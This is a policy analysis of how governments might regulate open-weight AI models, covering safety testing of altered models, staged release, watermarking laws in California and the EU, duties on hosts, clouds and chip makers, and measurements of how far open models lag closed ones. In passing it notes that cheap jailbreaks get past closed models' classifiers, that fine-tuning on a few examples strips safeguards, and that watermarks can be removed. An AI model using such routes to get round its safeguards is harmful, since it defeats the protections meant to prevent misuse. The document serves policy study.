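Few developers have reported tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open models released in 2025, each from a different developer. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only OpenAI, which developed gpt-oss, reported testing maliciously altered versions of its model. The others may have run such tests without publishing them.

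Even thorough testing gives only a minimum estimate of what a model could do, because other people may have better data or may combine the model with tools that did not exist when it was tested. The developer can repeat the tests on its own copy as techniques improve.

### Releasing a model in stages

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model as a service, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. It can then see what people ask, correct faults and strengthen the model's refusals. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues suggest allowing a wide range of fine-tuning data at this stage, so that the developer sees realistic misuse before it releases the weights.

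A trial period before the weights are published works best for finding accidental faults and common forms of misuse. Someone planning a serious attack can wait for the weights, so each stage of the release needs a condition for moving to the next. If the developer has already announced a publication date and will not change it, the trial provides information but little protection.

Some technical schemes would let outsiders hold part of a model without being able to run it independently. A developer could publish most of the model's layers and keep the rest on its servers. This slows the model down because the two parts have to exchange data, and outsiders may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has prepared, but current methods handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Casper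 and colleagues treat these schemes as possible steps towards open release, since running the model still requires the developer's cooperation.

### Jailbreaks and outside research

Rathi and Radford note that people have found jailbreaks that take few resources, even for closed services with dedicated classifiers. A fair comparison should therefore assume that some users will get past a closed model's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues did this by comparing gpt-oss in biology with a version of o3 that did not refuse. Closed and open-weight models differ most after someone discovers a problem, because only a closed provider can then correct it for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

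Open weights, however, help researchers find such problems. O'Brien's team published its models, and the later study that found different recovery rates used them. DeepSeek's R1 similarly let independent researchers examine a model close to the best of its time. Outsiders can rarely alter a closed model this freely. But Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers impose legal terms or technical obstacles that discourage safety testing. A law could protect researchers who test these models in good faith.

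Filtering can also harm legitimate research, because a model that knows little virology is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. Rathi and Radford suggest that a closed provider could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. An open developer could publish the filtered weights and offer the unfiltered model only through a service, though researchers would then depend on the developer's permission.

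### Duties an open developer can meet

The most useful rule would require developers to test altered versions of a very capable model before publishing it. They would report how much effort they assumed an adversary would make, what the altered model could do, and where the tests were weak. An outside evaluator should have enough time and access to challenge the results. Because such tests can be expensive, the rule should apply only to models that could plausibly be dangerous, and a government institute could run the tests for small developers.

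A rule based on these tests would not have to prescribe a particular safeguard. That is an advantage while the methods are changing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described safeguards for open-weight models as still immature. A developer that had successfully filtered its data would pass the tests more easily. Trained refusals would make little difference to the result, but developers should still include them because they discourage casual misuse.

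The developer should also disclose which subjects it filtered, how much it removed and how it measured the effect. For the most capable models, a regulator could require the developer to offer the model as a hosted service for a trial period before publishing the weights, and certain findings would delay publication. After publication, the developer could still have to investigate reported faults, repeat important tests, publish corrections and warn users.

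A duty to monitor users or check their identities should apply to whoever runs the model as a service, including the original developer if it offers one.

If an altered version exceeds the limit for dangerous abilities, the developer could retrain the model without the relevant knowledge and test it again, or keep the weights private and offer the model only as a service.

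## Rules aimed at hosts, clouds and users

After a developer has published a model, a legislature can still place duties on others, even if the developer is abroad. These duties can apply to the hosts, cloud companies, inference providers and other businesses that handle the model, to the people who run it, and to the makers of the chips it runs on.

| Party | What a rule could require | Who would probably comply | Who would probably not |
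|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Remove unlawful models after a complaint | Established sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub | File-sharing networks, sites in uncooperative countries |
| Cloud company | Check customers' identities, stop offering a banned model | Large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft | Small foreign clouds |
| Inference provider | Filter requests, watch for misuse, mark what the model produces | Companies with business customers | Anonymous sites that take cryptocurrency |
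| Business using a model | Keep safeguards in place, label content | Companies with lawyers and a reputation | Employees who use forbidden tools anyway |
| Individual | Not make or share certain material | Most people, if the law is clear | People who expect nobody to find out |
| Chip maker | Build in location checks or limits on use | Makers of new advanced chips | Owners of older or smuggled chips |

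California and the EU both have laws on marking AI-generated content, but the laws bind different parties.

### How the marking laws work

The two main ways to put a hidden mark on a picture are metadata and watermarks. Metadata is a record attached to the file. It may name the model and the time of creation, and a cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered it. A watermark is a pattern in the picture itself that software can detect but people can't see. Neither is hard to remove. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis for legislators, notes that screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing software can strip watermarks. People can also fake a watermark by passing a real photograph through an AI system that adds its mark and changes nothing else.

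California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026. It originally covered developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. A developer that licensed its system to others had to require them by contract to keep the marking function. If the developer learned that a licensee had disabled the function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*).

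An open-weight developer could hardly obey this rule. The Apache 2.0 licence gives everyone permanent rights to use and change a model, and the developer cannot revoke them over a missing watermark. Users also receive these rights without signing anything, so there may be no contract that could include the requirement.

California replaced the rule less than two months after it took effect. SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and applied immediately. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), sets out a new procedure:

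1. When a developer licenses its system, it tells the licensee about the licensee's obligations.
2. If it knows that an "identifiable" licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using and distributing the system, and to report which it did.
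4. If the licensee does neither or fails to report, the developer informs the state's Attorney General.

The developer does not have to monitor or investigate its licensees. TechNet, a trade association, had complained that an earlier draft made developers police what others did downstream. But SB 1000 also removed the threshold of a million users, which extends the act to anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative system, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Small open-weight developers that fell below the threshold now have duties under the act.

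A separate amendment, AB 853, passed in 2025, covers hosts. From 1 January 2027, a website that offers weights or source code for download must not knowingly make available a system that does not add the required marks. The text in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) covers both free and paid downloads and has no exception for older models. SB 1000 left this duty unchanged.

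In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video, whereas California's law leaves out text. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark, but only a watermark for plain text, which cannot carry metadata.

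The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* includes a statement from the chairs of the group that drafted the European marking rules, who called those rules aligned with California's. Both sets of rules agree on what makes a good mark, but they differ considerably on who has to add it and who has to act when it disappears.

### One image generator under both laws

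Suppose a ten-person company in San Francisco publishes an image generator on Hugging Face in January 2027 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The release includes a program that runs the model and adds both kinds of mark to every picture.

California's law applies to the company despite its size. It has to offer a free tool that checks pictures for its marks, and it has to tell licensees about their obligations, which it could probably do on the download page. In the EU, its duties depend on what it published. Article 50 covers AI systems but not general-purpose models by themselves, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. If the company had published only the weights, it would have no marking duty there. If it had also included a ready-to-use program, a regulator might treat the package as a system. The free licence would not exempt the company in that case, because open-source systems remain fully subject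 to Article 50, according to William Fry.

A week later, an anonymous user deletes the code that adds the marks and uploads the altered version. The company does not have to look for it. If someone reports it, the company has to decide whether an account name makes the user "identifiable", which SB 1000 does not define. If it decides that the user is identifiable, it would send a notice, since its licence gives it no right to end the user's authorisation. If the user ignores the notice, the Attorney General receives a report about the account, whose owner may live on another continent.

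Hugging Face is easier to reach. Once it knows that the altered version adds no marks, it must stop offering that version or face a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers, large online platforms and camera makers, but that clause does not mention hosts, so the total a host could owe is uncertain. Hugging Face does not have to test every upload, because the rule covers only hosts that "knowingly" offer such a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models on the site in 2025, far too many to check by hand.

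The host's duty could still be much wider than it looks. Weights don't attach metadata to images; separate software does. A strict court could therefore conclude that most image generators offered as bare weights break the rule, and that a host which understands how they work knows this. Or a court could take a lenient view and ask only whether the uploader had removed an existing mark. The lenient reading seems closer to what legislators wanted, but the text is ambiguous.

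The AI Act has no matching duty for hosts of models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also leave out services that only pass on content other people generated, but encourage these services to preserve the marks.

Next, a French company trains the altered version on a few thousand portraits and sells it as a photo app. In a nearly identical example, the guidelines treat a company that modifies an existing system, perhaps with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name as the provider of the new system. They mention no minimum amount of computing, unlike the one-third test for general-purpose models. The company could have relied on the original developer's built-in marking, but Stephenson Harwood notes that it would have to demonstrate that the marking works. The marking does not work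 in the altered version, so the company has to add its own. National authorities can fine it up to the same limits that apply to model providers.

Finally, suppose someone runs the altered version at home and posts a fake photograph of a politician. The EU's duty to label deepfakes does not apply to personal, non-professional activity. From January 2027, California will require large social networks and search engines to look for standard provenance data and show users what they find, but they would find none in this picture. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the original 2024 act and SB 1000, has warned that visible labels may lead people to assume that everything unlabelled is real.

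A developer can make the mark harder to remove by building it into the model. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels so that every picture contained a hidden signature. Deleting a line of code no longer removed the mark, and the team could still identify more than 90% of pictures after cropping away nine tenths of each. But Hu and colleagues (2024) removed the signature by fine-tuning the model again, without visibly harming its pictures.

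A program running on a home computer needs a secret key to add signed metadata to a picture. If the key comes with the download, anyone can extract it and sign false records. The EU's code acknowledges that a provider may be unable to protect the key in a local deployment.

The first draft of that code suggested that open-weight developers build marking into the weights during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final version only encourages this for developers that offer a model separately from any system, as Slaughter and May note. Requiring it would have done some good, because most businesses that download a model have no reason to remove a watermark, and their pictures would carry one by default. But people making deceptive pictures would use a version without the watermark.

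### Licence terms and acceptable-use policies

California's first attempt relied on licences, as do many developers who want to forbid harmful uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 106 models (21.2%) had an acceptable-use policy mentioned in the card or licence. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT covered 61.4% of the models.

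A developer's usage policy can contradict the licence on its models. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, but it releases most of them under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy on their model cards. Someone who breaks the policy can argue that the licence allows any use.

Even a consistent set of terms may not bind anyone. A software licence normally works through copyright. A person who breaks its conditions loses permission to copy the program and becomes an infringer. But copyright requires a human author, and no court has settled whether weights that a computer calculated have one. If they don't, the developer has to rely on contract law, which requires the user to have agreed to the terms. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. A developer can make people click to accept the terms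 before they download the weights, but that doesn't cover someone who gets a copy from a friend.

The developer also has to find out about the breach. The provider of a closed model may notice if a debt collector uses it to write threats, and can then close the account. But if the debt collector runs an open-weight model on its own server, the developer will probably never know. The study proposes new licences written for models and combined with standard use policies. These would remove the contradictions but would not help developers detect breaches.

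Licence terms work best on companies that want to obey them. A bank's lawyers will read a model's licence before the bank adopts the model, and may reject the model if the conditions are unclear. A statute is the better tool for conduct that a legislature considers dangerous, because it applies to people who never accepted any terms and does not depend on the developer to enforce it.

### Hosts and payment companies against abusive image models

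The longest record of pressure on hosts concerns sexual images of real people. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, people have used open-source models to build cheap websites and phone apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Such sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. That February, fake nudes of 16 eighth-grade pupils circulated at one California middle school.

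Many of the models involved are small additions to a general image generator, trained to reproduce one person's face and body. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 models made to depict identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, and 96% depicted women. Users had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The sites' rules already prohibited much of this material.

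Payment companies got Civitai to ban models of real people, which those rules had not done. The site introduced the ban in May 2025, the same month it lost its card processor, which objected to its sexual content. 404 Media reported that users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The two figures come from different searches and leave out private exchanges, so they cannot show how much abuse the ban prevented. They do show that a host can quickly remove most of its models of real people when its income depends on it, and that the next host has to act too.

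A payment company has leverage only over sites that sell something. Civitai charged for memberships and for generating images on its servers, but a volunteer who shares files through a peer-to-peer network doesn't need a card processor.

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels policy institute CEPS, proposes that the EU place legal duties on Hugging Face, GitHub and similar sites, which it calls the chokepoint that model files pass through. The EU's Digital Services Act already obliges hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a host that ignores a clear report can become liable for the content, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it describes Hugging Face as having no regulatory mandate. These rules usually don't cover capable models without safeguards, because sharing such models is usually legal. A duty on hosts would therefore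 need a legal definition of the models they must remove.

Hosts would also need a way to recognise those models. A site can block exact copies by checking each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, against a list of known hashes, but changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash. Comparing the weights themselves would catch light modifications but takes more computation. Even a good system would miss copies on sites that do not use it, and CEPS acknowledges that files spread through mirrors and file-sharing networks in many countries.

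Criminal law can reach the people who keep the files as well as the hosts. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill with a new offence of possessing, making or distributing an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Because the offence concerns the tool, police do not have to prove that its owner made particular pictures with it. The offence does not make a general image generator illegal just because someone could misuse it.

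To enforce a rule against users, police still have to find the person who broke it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. They learned of him because Instagram reported his account after he allegedly sent some of the images to a boy. Neither the developer nor a host could have seen what he was doing. Someone who never shared the images would have been much harder to catch.

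### Clouds, inference providers and businesses

An inference provider controls its service as fully as a closed developer does, so most of the rules written for closed services could apply to inference providers with few changes. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises businesses that such providers may offer contractual protections and established security controls. Customers have commercial reasons to want some of these safeguards, but not necessarily the ones that protect other people.

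A cloud company that only rents out machines can see who pays the bill and how much computing they use, but usually not which model they run or what they ask it. A government could easily order Amazon or Microsoft to remove a banned model from their own catalogues. If it ordered them to stop customers from loading the same model onto rented machines, they would have to inspect customers' private files or trust what customers declare. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a more modest rule, under which American cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model with worrying capabilities. This would help trace serious training runs, but the reporting requirement would not cover someone who rents a machine to run a finished model.

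A few countries could regulate a large share of the world's rented machines. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which companies sell computing, in only 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions with the chips that AI models need. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and the rest of the world had 52. An American rule for clouds would therefore affect users in many countries that had no say in it. Gomes considers this dependence a reason to protect access to open weights, which let a country run a model on its own hardware.

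Businesses that put a model into a product are the most exposed to ordinary law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product is still liable if a defect injures someone. An injured customer could therefore sue the company even if an anonymous volunteer had altered the model, which gives the company a reason to test what it downloads. Victims of deliberate misuse are in a weaker position, because the person who harmed them may not have used any company's product.

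### Controls built into chips

Everyone who runs a model needs a chip, so chip makers seem to be the last point of control. Gomes would shift regulation to them, so that weights could circulate freely while the hardware enforced some limits. One proposal, called FlexHEG, would add a tamper-resistant component to advanced chips. The component would hold a secret key and use it to sign statements about the chip's work, a process called attestation, and a regulator or cloud company could check those statements. A chip could also block very large jobs that lacked a valid licence, or confirm its rough location by measuring how long signals took to reach known servers.

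These controls suit large amounts of computing. They could help to enforce export rules or reveal a secret training run that used thousands of chips. They would do much less to prevent people from altering open models, although Gomes lists that among their purposes. He cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards. One advanced chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, so in ten minutes it performs 6 × 10^17, less than a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A limit low enough to cover that work would also cover almost every student and small business that fine-tunes a model.

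A chip also cannot easily detect whether a calculation serves a hospital or a fraudster. It could check for weights on a forbidden list, but someone could disguise them by changing the numbers slightly. Even after the controls became compulsory in new chips, people would still have older chips without them for years, including the graphics cards in home computers. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware and the risk to civil liberties from machines that report on their owners. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, has rejected built-in kill switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

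Smuggling would remain a problem too. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Location checks might have revealed where those chips went, but could not have revealed what anyone ran on them.

### Proposals to restrict Chinese open models

In the summer of 2026, the debate over hosts and clouds came to focus on China. Some Trump administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models, according to MacCarthy in Tech Policy Press. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against the idea. The July industry letter against premature restrictions had grown to 77 signatories, including Google but not Anthropic or Amazon, when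 ComplexDiscovery reported on it, and later passed 230.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied critics' accusations that the company wanted a ban, according to *Responsibility follows control*. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. MacCarthy also wants rules based on such tests, which would treat dangerous American and Chinese models alike. A ban based on origin would remove harmless Chinese models and leave dangerous American ones available.

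Governments can restrict Chinese models in several ways, some much easier to enforce than others. A government can ban them from its own computers, as Texas did with DeepSeek on state devices in January 2025. State employees who ignore that ban can lose their jobs. A government can also extend the rule to contractors as a condition of payment, or order domestic hosts and clouds to drop named models. Senator Josh Hawley went furthest with a bill in January 2025 to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China, which might have made an ordinary download illegal.

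A ban based on origin would need to define a Chinese model, including whether Qwen is still Chinese after an American company fine-tunes it for medical notes and renames it. Lambert and Brand found that most new derivatives are built on Chinese models. A strict definition would therefore force many American businesses to replace products that had shown no fault, while a lenient one would let anyone avoid the ban with a little extra training. Investigators can often recognise a derivative by comparing its weights with the original's, but this would not work on a new model trained only on the original's answers.

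The purpose of the restriction also matters. If the concern is that user data will reach China, the obvious target is the company's own app, as in the Italian order against DeepSeek. If officials fear hidden faults in the weights, they can test the weights and issue a warning or ban based on the results. If they want to punish distillation, much of the burden would fall on American users. An essay in Just Security expresses doubt that export controls can decide who leads in AI when open releases and fine-tuning communities spread innovation around the world.

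### Does restriction move use out of sight?

MacCarthy and CEPS both think rules can reach the businesses where most people get their models. MacCarthy would welcome a ban that drove dangerous models underground. Gomes, who fears such a shift, argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to private copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and nobody will be able to audit what they do.

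Gomes supports this with the smuggling case and a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. This is good evidence that people evade restrictions and have the means to do so, but it does not show how many people stop using a tool when it is restricted. An organisation with one offender counts the same in the survey as one where everybody ignores the rule. The survey also covered public tools, many of which are closed services.

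The evidence on the other side is also incomplete. Civitai's ban and Italy's block on ChatGPT both had an immediate effect, but many users got around each of them. Neither involved a capable open-weight language model, and nobody could count the copies that people kept at home.

The effect of banning a model depends heavily on how well its use was supervised before the ban. Suppose 1,000 companies use a model through an inference provider that blocks 80% of harmful requests. A government bans the model, and some of the companies continue with private copies that have no filter. If all the companies make harmful requests at the same rate, the ban reduces harm only if fewer than 200 of them continue. The limit is lower if the most harmful users are also the most determined to keep using the model, which seems likely.

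If the provider had filtered nothing, or if the companies had already been running the model privately, the ban would remove no supervision. Gomes's objection is therefore strongest against banning models from well-run services, and weak against removing altered models that people download because they have no safeguards. He accepts that supervised alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored clouds, would keep more people where auditors can see them, except those who want to avoid oversight.

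## How soon open models match restricted ones

A restriction on closed models keeps an ability from the public only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. The capability lag is the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one. A government can use a lag of several months to prepare, but if the lag is only a few weeks, the restriction mostly determines who gets the ability early.

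### The same release with a long lag and a short one

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on 1 March 2027 that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The developer gives the model to the government and selected defenders for a 30-day review, then sells filtered access to everyone else. An open-weight model reaches the same ability either 180 or 90 days after the public release.

| | 180-day lag | 90-day lag |
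|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders get the model | 1 March | 1 March |
| Customers get the filtered service | 31 March | 31 March |
| Anyone can download an equally capable model | 27 September | 29 June |
| Defenders' head start over unrestricted users | 210 days | 120 days |

If defenders need 150 days to fix the flaws that the model finds, they finish on 29 July. That is two months before attackers get an unfiltered model under the longer lag, but a month after they get one under the shorter lag.

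This example counts the lag from the public release, as most studies do. But an open developer working independently might reach the ability 180 days after 1 March, however long the review took. Its model would arrive on 28 August, giving defenders a 180-day head start. The review would not have delayed unrestricted users, and paying customers would have had the ability only 150 days before them. Which version is more realistic depends on how much open developers learn from closed models.

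Both lags in the table resemble recent ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open model, was 93 days behind.

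### Ways of measuring the lag

Raschka scores models on an index that puts releases from different years on a common scale. For each open model, he finds the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as high, then counts the days from then to the open model's release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These figures show no steady trend.

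*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era, and concludes that the time halves with each era. It took 8.5 months for reasoning models, starting from OpenAI's o1, and 4.8 months for agents, starting from Claude Opus 4.5. The trend is based on only three eras, though, and the latest figure rises to six months if the starting point is GPT-5.2.

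An open model's lag at release can also understate how long people had to wait. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Kimi K3 scored below it on Raschka's index, but K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November. Someone who wanted an open model at Fable 5's level might have waited 148 days, more than twice K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

The Arena website ranks models by user preference. People compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the top closed model's rating was 3.3% higher than the top open model's in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. With the top model at 1,503, the 3.3% gap is about 50 points, which does not translate into a lag in months. Under the usual chess formula, voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the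 time.

Government institutes use their own tests to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads open models and runs them on its own servers, and some of its tests are unpublished. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembles, and their release dates show the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for most of 2025.

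A regulator who looked only at training compute would expect open models to match restricted ones much later than they do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI had used more than three times as much for GPT-4 almost three years earlier, and Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 is 11 times K2.5's compute. Yet K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index of general ability.

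### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
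| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | Votes on Arena | 3.3% of the rating |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Estimates differ partly because they compare different models. Epoch's four-month average dates from before Kimi K3, and Stanford's figure is older still. The choice of test matters at least as much. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, close to the 92.9% of Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Developers can fit their models to public tests, intentionally or not.

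Ergo also compared better with Claude Opus 5.5 on a public test than on private tasks. On the public coding test DeepSWE, Amazon (2026) scored Ergo at 74.2% and Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4% and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. *How far behind are open models?*, an older comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

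Analysts also choose different release dates. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model until it published the weights on 27 July, so 27 July is the relevant date for a restriction.

Even a single index leaves much uncertainty about how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch scored Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 in April 2026, with an error range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of closed models from GPT-5, released the previous August, to Claude Opus 4.7, released four days before K2.6.

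Until the summer of 2026, American officials and AI executives commonly put China 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Kimi K3 made those estimates out of date. Artificial Analysis (2026), whose indexes many of these comparisons use, rated K3 about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute therefore overstated China's progress when he argued that it had caught up, a claim reported in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

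K3's position also varied widely by subject. It beat Fable 5 in Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see. But The Decoder reported that K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath, on which some closed models scored close to 90%. A government that restricts a model because of one dangerous ability needs to know how far open models lag in that ability.

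UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network with no active defenders, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. However, it completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

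Moonshot released K3.1 Pro three months later, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the published model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. K3 had solved 33.3%, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%. Removing the material therefore gave up only a small part of the improvement over K3. It also had little effect on what attackers could download, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

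### How many people can run the models

A published model can still be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used to test GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need at least 12 of them just to hold the weights. Ergo is smaller, at 1.1 trillion parameters, but Amazon designed it to run best on Amazon's own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's doubts about how easy Ergo will be to run elsewhere at first.

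People with ordinary computers therefore face a longer lag. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. Small models like these also account for most of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked, so total downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model like K3.

The largest open models spread mainly through companies that run them for others. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an inference provider known for hosting open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Open models therefore now do a large volume of work on machines whose owners a regulator can identify. The comparison does not give their share of all traffic, because it mixes figures from different months and leaves out ChatGPT.

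Hardware requirements delay hobbyists much more than they delay a criminal group with a budget. Serious attackers can rent machines, and the cost is unlikely to stop them. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

### Distillation and the accusations against Moonshot

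Open developers can shorten the lag by distilling the closed models they are trying to match, which means training on those models' answers. Developers also routinely distil their own models, for example to make a cheaper version. The dispute is about large-scale distillation of a competitor's model without permission.

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable. He described a covert, industrial-scale operation behind Kimi K3 and alleged that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, called the alleged conduct theft and industrial espionage. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek and others.

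Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, had denied distillation the day before Kratsios's post and credited K3's progress to the company's own architecture. The Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments entirely unfounded. Several AI researchers also doubted that Moonshot had had enough time to distill Fable 5, because the June shutdown meant outsiders had been able to use it for only about 18 days when K3 launched. That might have been long enough for a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, but not for most of K3's training.

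K3's uneven abilities are weak evidence for or against distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain K3's poor results on cyber exploits. This is plausible, because Fable 5 blocked many hacking requests, so its answers would have contained few examples to learn from. But a developer that had put little effort into its model's hacking skills would get the same result. Anthropic's access logs, payment records and Moonshot's training data would be better evidence.

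K3.1 Pro's improvement may have depended less on other companies' models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. Reinforcement learning can work without a competitor's answers, so blocking distillation (training on those answers) would not necessarily have stopped the improvement.

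### Does restricting closed models slow open ones?

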